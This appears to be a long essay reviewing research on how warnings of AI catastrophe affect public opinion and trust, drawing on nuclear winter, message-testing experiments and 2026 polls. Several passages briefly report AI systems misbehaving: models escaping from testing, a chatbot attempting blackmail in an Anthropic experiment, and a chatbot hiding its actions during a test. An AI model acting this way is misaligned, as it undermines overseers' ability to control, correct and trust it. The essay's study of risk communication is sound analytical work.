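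The Kuwait fires were evidence against one step of the nuclear winter argument, that the smoke would rise high into the atmosphere. They did not refute that step, because hundreds of separate oil fires heat the air far less intensely than a whole city burning at once. Since then, smoke from very large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 has reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further, as the theory predicts.

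Current climate models support the basic idea of nuclear winter. Joshua Coupe and colleagues (2019) simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found summer temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than five billion people could starve after such a war. Both results depend on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos, modelled fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a severe global effect. Critics reply that Reisner's team assumed too little fuel on the ground.

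The overstatement doesn't seem to have destroyed the credibility of nuclear winter. Research slowed in the 1990s, but the end of the Cold War explains that at least as well as the failed Kuwait forecast does. Some of Sagan's original co-authors helped revive the research in the 2000s. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that the models had encouraged him to act against the arms race. Politicians' memories of their own motives are weak evidence, but he evidently still took nuclear winter seriously.

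Sagan probably suffered more. In a 1987 column, well before Kuwait, Weigel called nuclear winter a "scare perpetrated by Carl Sagan", as though Sagan had invented it alone. In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him. Many people blamed colleagues' resentment of his fame, so the vote doesn't show how much the Kuwait forecast hurt his reputation.

The harm may also have spread to climate science. According to The New Yorker's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), sceptics about nuclear winter created institutions that later challenged global warming. Singer also became a prominent critic of climate science. This resembles the spreading damage that critics of lurid AI warnings fear, but the dates don't fit very well. The best known of these institutions, the George C. Marshall Institute, opened in 1984, seven years before the Kuwait forecast failed, and its founders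 wanted to defend Reagan's missile shield plan. They would have had political reasons to attack nuclear winter even if Sagan had been more careful, though his mistakes gave them better arguments.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

When ABC aired *The Day After*, viewers already knew that nuclear weapons were real, that governments admitted to having thousands of them, and what one had done to Hiroshima. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, and governments disagree about whether one is possible. A film about a takeover has to persuade people that the danger exists before it can show them what it would be like, so viewers have much more reason to treat it as fiction.

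In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want campaigners to talk about AI's effects on jobs and children instead of extinction. They treat *The Day After* as an exception because, in 1983, schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a good reason to expect an AI film to do less. But they also say *The Day After* changed both opinion and policy, and the surveys contradict them about opinion. If a film with those advantages didn't change people's policy views, a film about AI takeover seems unlikely to change many votes or ruin the cause.

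The strongest reply to this objection is that nuclear winter had no precedent either. No war had frozen the world's farmland, and the prediction came from a computer model, but scientists and at least one superpower's leader took it seriously. The atomic scientists of 1945 also warned about something that had not happened, since only one country had the bomb and the arms race had not begun.

This reply is partly right. A danger doesn't need an exact precedent if people can check the steps that lead to it. Sagan's team could point to volcanic eruptions that had cooled the Earth and dust storms that had cooled the surface of Mars, and later scientists could watch the smoke over Kuwait. People who warn about AI takeover can point to shutdown experiments and the OpenAI models that escaped a test in July 2026, which are evidence about steps in the argument, just as a forest fire is evidence about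 soot.

Nuclear winter added a new consequence to a war that people already feared, and scientists on both sides of the Cold War could use physics to calculate it. Nobody has comparable equations for what an AI system more capable than any yet built would try to do. Like nuclear winter, and unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, an AI takeover is a prediction rather than an event people have seen, and it has weaker support than nuclear winter had. People who warn about a takeover therefore have even more reason to copy the cautious parts of that history by publishing their argument before publicizing it and saying which steps researchers have observed and which they have only inferred.

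Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how much protection the wrong response to fear might offer. Americans who responded to the atomic scientists' warnings by wanting more bombs could at least hope the bombs would deter an attack. If the argument for loss of control is correct, a country that responds to the danger by racing to build superintelligence first gets no such protection, because its own system could escape control as easily as a rival's.

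## What tests of AI risk messages found

Since 2024 a few researchers have tested warnings about AI directly, instead of relying on evidence from warnings about smoking, climate change or nuclear war. Sober warnings of catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it, and didn't reliably make them less worried about the harms AI already causes. But when people had to choose between warnings of extinction and warnings about jobs or children, the extinction warnings did badly. None of the tests compared a lurid warning with a sober version of the same claim, which is what the dispute over sensational stories is about.

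### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Critics such as the editors of *Nature* say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read headlines about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing.

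Participants then rated AI's catastrophic risks, its current harms, such as bias and misinformation, and its benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the average rating.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
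|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The clearest result, in the first row, is that the headlines had a real but modest effect. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale and nobody else moving. Readers in Study 3 also answered the question on a ten-point scale, where the rise was only 0.31 and could have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run.

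The Study 2 result for impact fits poorly with the paper's title. People who had read about catastrophe expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This could be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Corrected for this, the result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the threshold. A p-value of 0.049, which is practically the same, would have counted as support for the distraction hypothesis.

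Study 3 is the main reason to doubt the fall. It was larger, and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a small rise of 0.11, and its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.3, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. The results suggest that a few headlines about catastrophe don't consistently reduce concern about present harms, though they may make those harms seem smaller in some circumstances.

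In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. Yet they gave the two kinds of harm similar scores for impact, which is odd because it rates a catastrophe for humanity as about as serious as misinformation. Many participants may have marked everything near the top of the scale, or may not have pictured the catastrophe at all.

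These experiments provide little evidence about lurid stories, because participants read alarming headlines written in a sober style, and read them only once. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about belief in conspiracies, support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI. Those results would help settle the wider dispute, but they aren't in the article's main text.

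The experiments also don't test whether talk of future risks distracts policymakers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says that the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks" to defend itself against regulation. His claim is about how companies influence regulators, so it could be true even if newspaper readers stayed as worried about bias as before. Researchers could test part of it by briefing some legislative staff on extinction risk and others on an unrelated subject, then asking both groups to divide ten hours of committee hearings among AI's problems. The fixed number of hours would make staff choose between problems, whereas a rating scale would let them call every problem important.

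### What a longer read did

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some Americans a packet they called "Doomsday". It contained seven or eight pages of extracts from three real publications: a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its chatbot attempted blackmail. The analysis included the 97 people who passed a reading test, none of whom had a background in computer science.

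Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers from before and after they read the packet. They found very strong evidence that it made people think worse of AI's effect on society and trust safety testing less. Their result on loss of control was inconclusive.

That last result probably understates the packet's effect, because the questions about control changed between the two surveys. Before reading, people said whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterwards, they said whether they agreed that humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off, a much stronger claim, so average agreement fell in every group. The 718 people in the experiment who read neutral explanations of AI answered the same questions, and they are a better comparison than the Doomsday readers' own earlier answers.

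| Change in average rating after reading | Doomsday packet | Explainers about language models | Explainers about recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Testing can prevent problems with AI | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |

Agreement about losing control fell much less among the Doomsday readers than among people who had read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The gap was smaller for people who had read about language models, but one of their articles said that nobody fully understands how these models work, and a later question asked about almost the same thing. The Doomsday packet therefore probably raised concern about loss of control. Hou and colleagues did not compare the groups in this way, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

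The loss of faith in testing should interest campaigners, because many of them want governments to make companies test their systems before release, and people who think testing can't prevent much have less reason to support that. Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning works best when the audience believes in the remedy, so writers who report a dangerous behaviour found in testing might want to point out that the test caught it.

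The experiment was mainly meant to compare two ways of describing AI. Half of the neutral readers saw versions with human-sounding language, in which models "think" and "make decisions", and half saw versions without it. The wording made little or no difference to their views. At least over a single sitting, what an article reported mattered more than whether it described the software as if it were a person, though critics of AI hype often blame such language for misleading people.

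After reading the Doomsday packet, people used more human-like language about AI when they described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot. This is only weak evidence of the misunderstanding that critics of takeover stories worry about, because the count included phrases such as "AI creates content", which someone can write without believing that the software is conscious.

### Why extinction came last in a message test

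The Seismic Foundation wanted to know which warnings would get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and participants picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times.

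A simple way to score a message is to subtract the times people picked it as weakest from the times they picked it as strongest. If people picked a message as strongest 600 times and as weakest 1,200 times, its score would be −600 out of 3,500, or about −17 per cent. A score of zero would mean people picked it equally often as strongest and weakest.

Of the six themes, jobs performed best overall, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

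This is useful evidence for a campaigner choosing a single advertisement, but much weaker evidence that warnings of extinction put people off. Participants had to pick a losing message every time, so a message could come last even if it would persuade thousands of people to sign a petition, or come first without persuading anyone. Participants weren't asked whether they believed the messages or trusted the people behind them, and no control group went without messages.

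Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could also lower a whole theme's average. People disliked the mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," and without it that theme's average would have been zero. Three different extinction warnings might have done better or worse, though probably not well enough to overtake the jobs theme.

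People's predictions of their own behaviour are also unreliable. Jobs came first in a test of what would make people act politically, yet focus groups give a reason to doubt that many would. Participants cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely saw politics as the answer and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

In one result about style, stating a risk worked better for messages about jobs and children than telling an emotionally vivid story that was remote from people's lives. Like the climate research on letters from the future, this result gives campaigners little reason to expect a more dramatic message to be more persuasive.

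### Does fear of death explain the result?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. First, according to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. Third, people tend to remember and engage with information that relates to their own lives, which is known as the self-reference effect.

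Their own test results count against the first explanation, that reminders of death make people turn away. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they scored higher than messages about existential risk. Messages about children scored higher still, even though people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

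Underestimating exponential growth could explain why people don't think an AI takeover is close, but not why they would resent hearing about one. Writers can avoid relying on readers' grasp of exponential growth by describing what an AI system did in a test instead of projecting a trend.

The self-reference effect fits the results better, since most people have a job or know a child. But personal relevance isn't always enough. In the climate experiment with letters from 2050, a letter in the voice of the parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger. A simpler explanation is that people know what losing a job is like, but many have never heard a convincing account of how AI could cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their explanations apply to AI.

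They also point to internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the 2023 statement on extinction and the first international AI safety summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news of a 16-year-old's suicide. This is decent evidence of what gets people's attention, but one news story can move these figures, and people don't necessarily search for everything they believe.

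The practical advice is to campaign on jobs and children, then use the resulting laws against larger dangers. For instance, independent audits and compulsory testing before release could help with both a chatbot that harms teenagers and a system that resists shutdown. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about takeover. Campaigners who do this without mentioning the danger they most fear would also face Nate Soares's objection about candour.

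### An evening at Harvard

Soares took part in a test of the blunt approach. On 11 March 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and answered audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 people said before and after.

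Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, because people chose from broad ranges and the middle answer moved from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range.

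| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been more ready to take in the objections, such as the idea that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but there were only ten experts, so the 20 per cent figure represents two people.

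The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour on another subject. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously. Of about 180 people in the room, 40 answered only the first survey, and the least impressed may have been the most likely to leave early. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93 per cent of the 89 already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

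Even so, the survey provides some evidence against the prediction that a stark message makes newcomers laugh. None of the 15 people who knew little about the subject gave a lower answer after hearing the message. The speaker explained his reasons and took questions, which may have helped. Someone who sees the same title in a bookshop doesn't get that explanation or a chance to ask questions.

The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally come from having heard one persuasive speaker. Respondents were not asked to explain the danger, so the results can't distinguish between the two. They were also not asked whether their trust in Soares had changed.

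### Films and "killer robots"

The experiments described so far used articles, slogans and a talk, but takeover stories reach many more people as films. The best test of the stories' political influence concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public.

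On Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe their 2018 experiment. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons".

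Neither the reminder nor the name changed average opinion. Carpenter had earlier found the same for the name, and the result for the reminder suggests that thinking about films doesn't make people dismiss the danger either. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

People who had watched a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than others did, and more strongly still if they had answered the questions about films first. The difference between fans and others can't show that films caused the opposition, because people who already distrust machines may choose to watch films about machines going wrong. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence, since people were randomly assigned to get those questions first. But it appeared only among the keenest fans, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will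 often find an effect in one of them by chance.

Appel and co-authors tested a full-length film instead of a reminder. They showed some people a film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Afterward, the first group had a clearer understanding of what humanoid robots are. This supports the common-sense view that films give people a picture of unfamiliar technology, but it doesn't show whether the picture is accurate.

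*Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment on Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons also depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated systems. If warnings about AI takeover work similarly, evidence about how real systems behave should change people's views more than a frightening name does.

### Who measures trust in the speaker?

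Hardly any of this research measures trust in the person who gives the warning. The nearest attempt is an experiment from April 2026, whose raw data Zhang (2026) published as *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In the experiment, 635 Chinese adults saw an invented social media post about a visible or invisible risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI system. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds, then rated its credibility. They also rated their trust in science both before and after.

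Asking people about their trust in science twice is useful because it could show whether one post changes their view of scientists in general. The published description of the data doesn't include the results. The experiment varied who was speaking and which risk they described, but not how much they exaggerated. With about 53 people in each of 12 combinations, it could detect only fairly large differences between individual combinations.

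Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for disagreeing with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. It suggests that comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war might provoke a backlash, either because people care a great deal about those other dangers or because they find the comparison hard to believe. It adds that the data don't establish this, and that someone who rejects the statement might still support action on AI. Researchers could test for a backlash cheaply by showing half of a new sample the statement without the comparison.

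### The missing experiment

To test whether lurid stories damage credibility, researchers would need to give people lurid and sober versions of the same claim. They should also vary drama and certainty separately. The two usually occur together, but a dramatic story can admit uncertainty and a dry sentence can be far too certain. Four short texts would cover the combinations, as in these invented examples.

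| | Uncertain | Certain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A future AI system might resist being shut down, and its makers might be unable to stop it. | A future AI system will resist being shut down, and its makers will be unable to stop it. |
| Dramatic | Picture the engineer who throws the switch and sees the machine still running. It could happen. | One night an engineer will throw the switch, and the machine will keep running. |

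A fifth group would read about something unrelated. The four warnings should come from the same scientist, give the same evidence, ask for the same remedy and take about the same time to read. Before the experiment, the researchers should test the warnings on separate readers to check that the dramatic versions are more vivid and the certain versions sound more certain, a kind of check that most studies of fear appeals skipped.

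Right after reading, participants would say how expert and honest they think the scientist is. Then they would explain in their own words how people might lose control of AI. Coders who don't know which text each person read would note whether the answer mentions hatred, consciousness or robots, and whether it mentions a system with the wrong goal that resists correction. Participants could also say whether they are more worried by a report about a chatbot that claims to be angry or a report about a chatbot that hid what it was doing during a test.

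Questions that test whether readers understood a warning should cover the points on which informed people disagree. *Why They Disagree* analysed the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast and found that their disputes over existential risk came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Readers who understand a warning should be able to say that it depends on questions like these, whether or not they accept it.

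The most important part would come two weeks later, when everyone, including the fifth group, would read a careful warning from a different scientist and rate that scientist and the argument. They could also send a real message to their representative. If people who had first read the dramatic and certain text trusted the second scientist less than the fifth group did, the critics would have evidence that one person's exaggeration harms another's credibility. If they trusted the second scientist more, the contrast would have helped the careful warning, as it helped moderate groups in some studies of protest. The researchers should explain the exaggerations to participants only after this second survey, because explaining them earlier would spoil the comparison.

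The experiment would have to be large because the damage to credibility with each reader may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1, researchers need about 1,570 people on each side of a comparison. Two of the four warnings express certainty and two express uncertainty, so about 785 people per warning would be enough to test the effect of certainty, and the same people could be used to test the effect of drama. If a quarter of participants didn't return for the second survey, each of the five groups would have to start with about 1,050 people. The total would be about 5,250, roughly half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

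A second, smaller sample should consist of legislative staff and journalists, who may judge an odd-sounding warning more harshly than the public does and have more influence over what happens next. Because people outside an experiment choose what to read, the researchers could first show another group only the titles and record which ones they click. Even if a dramatic title made each reader trust its author a little less, it might attract so many more readers that a campaigner would use it anyway, but readers would also have less trust in the next scientist to give a warning.

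## Public opinion before and after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Americans heard several stark warnings about AI within a week. In polls taken soon afterward, most people said they were worried about human survival, and only about a quarter thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a form of marketing. These results count against the idea that such warnings make the danger look ridiculous. They are much weaker evidence that the warnings persuaded people, because Americans had been turning against AI since at least the previous year.

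### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

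Much of what Coxon wrote was an argument about incentives. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make that choice alone. Some of his other claims went further than his evidence. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", but the support he gave, that everyone had seen the progress and that it was not slowing, is only a reason to expect them to get better at hacking.

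Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. This admission is better evidence than his estimate, because Hubinger is well placed to know whether his company has a plan.

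Other well-known people soon joined in. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and Coxon repeated his warning on CNN, in the interview that Gary Marcus criticised. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay asking American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay.

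Attacks on Coxon began within days. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Fox that the warning was "a well-orchestrated media op" meant to scare people into accepting a government takeover of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot* reports that Trump then blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*).

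On 24 September the news outlet Pirate Wires (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm representing many prominent AI safety figures had booked Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. The conservative site RedState covered the story the next day in Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

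If the Pirate Wires report is correct, Coxon's denial was untrue, and listeners would have fair reason to trust him less about things only he witnessed. That would not affect Hubinger's reply or show that Coxon was insincere. In the widely reported version of events that Goertzel summarises, Coxon left two months before his company shares vested, so leaving as a stunt would have been expensive for him.

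### What worried people that month

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after the resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Together these groups made up 63 per cent of respondents, while another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

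Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University published a national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73 per cent of adults were either very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Neither question asked how AI might do it. Someone who feared terrorists would use a chatbot to design a virus could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned, without believing AI could escape human control. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Even if everyone who chose the agents was also concerned about survival, at least 40 per cent of Americans (73 minus 33) were concerned about survival but did not say autonomous agents worried them more. The 73 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure belief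 in an AI takeover.

Many people still feared that AI would act on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would do so to harm people. In Britain, YouGov (2026) asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern that week.

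People can believe a warning from someone they don't trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Yet about half of the people in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction genuinely believed it, against 26 per cent who thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. If about three-quarters of the public distrust these leaders and half think they mean their warnings, at least roughly a quarter must do both. This is reasonable, just as a town might not trust a chemical company to run its plant safely but still believe its manager when he says the plant could explode.

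These answers are evidence against the claim that people widely dismiss extinction warnings as advertising. They are weaker evidence about whether exaggeration damages the credibility of careful people, because both questions were about company leaders and did not measure trust in Coxon or in academics who study AI risk. Politico's poll also ended more than a week before the Pirate Wires story.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Support for stopping development depended on the choices offered. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause because AI was already "good enough", and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to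 slow down. Many of Politico's 48 per cent would probably have chosen to slow down if they could, so the figure probably overstates support for a halt.

### How much worry came before the warnings

Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. The March poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) gives the first two results.

| | More harm | More good | No opinion |
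|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The whole rise came before March, at least five months before Coxon resigned. An NBC News survey from that period, described by The Washington Times (2026), gives the same impression. Of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed between 27 February and 3 March, 57 per cent said that AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite. Only 26 per cent viewed AI favourably, and only Iran scored lower among the subjects in the survey.

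But a question about daily life could easily miss the effect of a warning about extinction. Someone might read Coxon's posts, become more afraid for humanity, and still expect AI to keep helping with their homework or shopping. To measure the effect of the September warnings, pollsters would need to have asked the same question about extinction just before and just after 8 September.

The available questions about extinction differ too much in wording to compare opinion before and after the warnings. Two polls from April 2023 show how much wording matters. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Eleven days later, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how likely extinction from AI was. Only 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely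 within ten years, and 22 per cent within 50. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in 11 days, and people can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely.

Later polls also varied in wording. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 poll that asked almost the same question as YouGov's. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a 2026 poll in which the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction.

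| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| April 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (MarketingProfs) | 36% |
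| May–June 2026 | Extinction from AI likely (Jain) | 27% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune) | 63% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% |

The last row is 27 points higher than the first, but the wording may account for some of the difference, since "could threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will end" and more people will agree with it. The figures for 2023 and 2024, which fell from 46 to 36 per cent, are a fairer comparison because the wording hardly changed.

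Even a clear jump in the polls in September would be hard to attribute to Coxon. Anthropic had disclosed that summer that its models, like OpenAI's, had escaped from testing, and people may have been reacting more to those events than to what anyone said about them. Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman and Musk also all spoke within about a week, so a national poll can't separate the effect of a researcher's stark warning from that of a chief executive's essay.

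A pollster that happened to be interviewing people that week could make a better comparison, between those who answered on 7 September and those who answered on 10 September. Both groups would have seen the same summer news and answered before Amodei published his essay.

### Why liberals became more worried than conservatives

In 2023, liberals and conservatives in the United States were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, at 42 and 45 per cent. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

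The size of the divide depends on the question. The table adds results from Politico's poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September.

| Answer in September 2026 | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
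| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Pause AI development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% of Democrats | 73% of Republicans | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% of Democrats | 40% of Republicans | 36 |

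The two political sides disagree most about Trump and least about whether safety should come first. Most Trump voters also see AI as a real danger. Nearly equal shares of Trump and Harris voters told Politico's pollster that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

Several things could have made liberals more worried. Voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, and Trump and Sacks were telling Republicans that the alarm was a plot, which could have held conservative concern down while liberal concern rose. But Republicans were getting mixed signals. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was due to appear at an event with Sanders and Coxon to call for tighter controls on AI, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, expressed mild caution. In the poll of likely voters, 42 per cent of Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy, so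 many of them may not have been following his lead closely.

Liberals may also have been reacting to who was in power. A Democrat was president in 2023, but by 2026 Trump was urging the industry to move at full speed, and 86 per cent of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI policy. People who distrust a government have more reason to fear a dangerous technology it supervises. If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow or reverse under a Democratic president who favours AI.

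Alternatively, liberals may have come to dislike AI companies in general and expressed that dislike whenever a pollster mentioned a danger. The gap was 24 points on whether AI's risks are very serious and 10 points on the destruction of humanity, which fits this explanation, although the two polls divided their answers differently. A stronger test would ask the same people about extinction, privacy and discrimination, since general dislike should produce a similar gap on all three.

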